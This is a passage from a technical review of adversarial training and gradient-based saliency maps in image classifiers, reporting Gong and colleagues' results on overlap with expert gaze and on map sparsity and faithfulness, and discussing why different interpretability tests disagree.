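*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) compared gradient maps with human gaze. It used CUB-GHA, a set of bird photographs in 200 classes with records of where experts looked while identifying the birds. The score is the overlap between the 5% of pixels with the highest values in the gradient map and the 5% the experts looked at most. Two random selections would overlap by about 5%.

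Instead of setting a fixed budget, the training subtracts a cost for large perturbations. If g is the gradient of the loss and the loss is nearly linear, the inner maximum is

$$\max_\delta\;\Big(g\cdot\delta-\frac{1}{4\varepsilon}\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2\Big)=\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2^2$$

and the best perturbation is δ = 2εg. Here ε is the strength of a penalty on the gradient, so it isn't comparable with the budgets in other experiments. Gong and colleagues also trained networks with a version that weights each pixel by the gaze data.

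| ε | Overlap, plain ℓ2 training | Overlap, gaze-weighted training | Clean accuracy, gaze-weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.42% | 33.42% | 67.58% |
| 0.1 | 32.92% | 35.07% | 67.50% |
| 0.5 | 33.52% | 38.74% | 66.56% |
| 1.0 | 34.22% | 42.63% | 66.65% |
| 5.0 | 31.83% | 50.62% | 64.99% |

Plain ℓ2 training barely changed the overlap and lowered it slightly at the highest strength. The results for the top 10% of pixels were similar. Gaze-weighted training raised the overlap substantially, but only because its training used data on where experts look. Its perturbations raise the loss at pixels that drew little gaze and lower it at pixels that drew a lot, which makes the network more likely to rely on the pixels experts looked at most.

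Gong and colleagues tested several other norms on ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, using DiffROAR and the Gini index, but they didn't compare these norms with gaze. With one attack step, their ℓ∞ version is exactly FGSM. The group norm limits the perturbation's ℓ2 length in each group of pixels. The elastic net penalizes both the gradient's absolute values and their squares, and its two numbers are the strengths of these penalties.

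| One-step training | DiffROAR | Gini index | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.81% | 46.53% | 89.04% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 2.95% | 56.73% | 90.46% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 2.12% | 62.04% | 84.13% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.10 | 1.97% | 65.53% | 78.85% |
| Group norm, ε = 0.10 | 2.57% | 50.07% | 86.83% |
| Group norm, ε = 1.00 | 0.40% | 52.70% | 83.80% |
| Elastic net, 0.01 and 0.05 | 3.24% | 57.35% | 87.67% |

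The ε values apply to normalised pixels, not the usual 0-to-1 scale. FGSM training made the gradients steadily sparser as ε grew, as the theory of Lunk and colleagues predicts. But DiffROAR was highest at the smallest ε, then fell almost to the ordinary network's score. The differences are only about a point, so they are weak evidence that small ε values produce more faithful maps, though better evidence that sparsity and faithfulness don't always rise together.

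### Why the tests disagree

Recognising a metamer depends on a whole layer, while predicting a unit depends on how the layer divides its information among units. Suppose two networks have the representations R(x) and QR(x) in their last hidden layers, where Q is a rotation. The second network can compensate in its output weights and give exactly the same class scores. Distances between activations are also unchanged:

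$$\lVert QR(x)-QR(x')\rVert_2=\lVert R(x)-R(x')\rVert_2$$

Both networks therefore have the same metamers at this layer, and people would recognise them equally well. But each unit in the second network mixes units from the first, so its response could be much harder to predict. Adversarial training could make a layer's overall content more human-like without making its units easier to understand.

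A network might identify a bird from its wing while experts look at its head. Its gradient map would then match their gaze poorly, even though people could recognise the bird in the network's images and understand a unit that detects wing patterns. In the bird photographs, the ordinary network's maps covered most of the body, while the experts often looked at one part, such as the head. Gaze records also show only where people looked, not which details they used to decide.

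Results from Colin and colleagues fit this distinction. The click score had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with the overlap between the regions that networks used and those that people attended to, but six networks are too few to rule out a moderate link.

### FGSM and PGD

None of these studies reports a test in which human participants compared FGSM-trained and PGD-trained networks. The test by Ross and Doshi-Velez also lacks this comparison because it left out their FGSM-trained networks. Feather and colleagues compared adversarial training with both ordinary training and training on random perturbations, but report no separate result for single-step adversarial training.

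Gong and colleagues come closest, since they compared gradient maps after one-step and seven-step training on ImageNette. They judged the visual quality of the two kinds of map themselves and found it similar, but they did not ask participants to recognise an object or predict a response. The seven-step maps were less sparse with the ℓ∞ version, which compares FGSM with PGD, but sparser with the elastic net.
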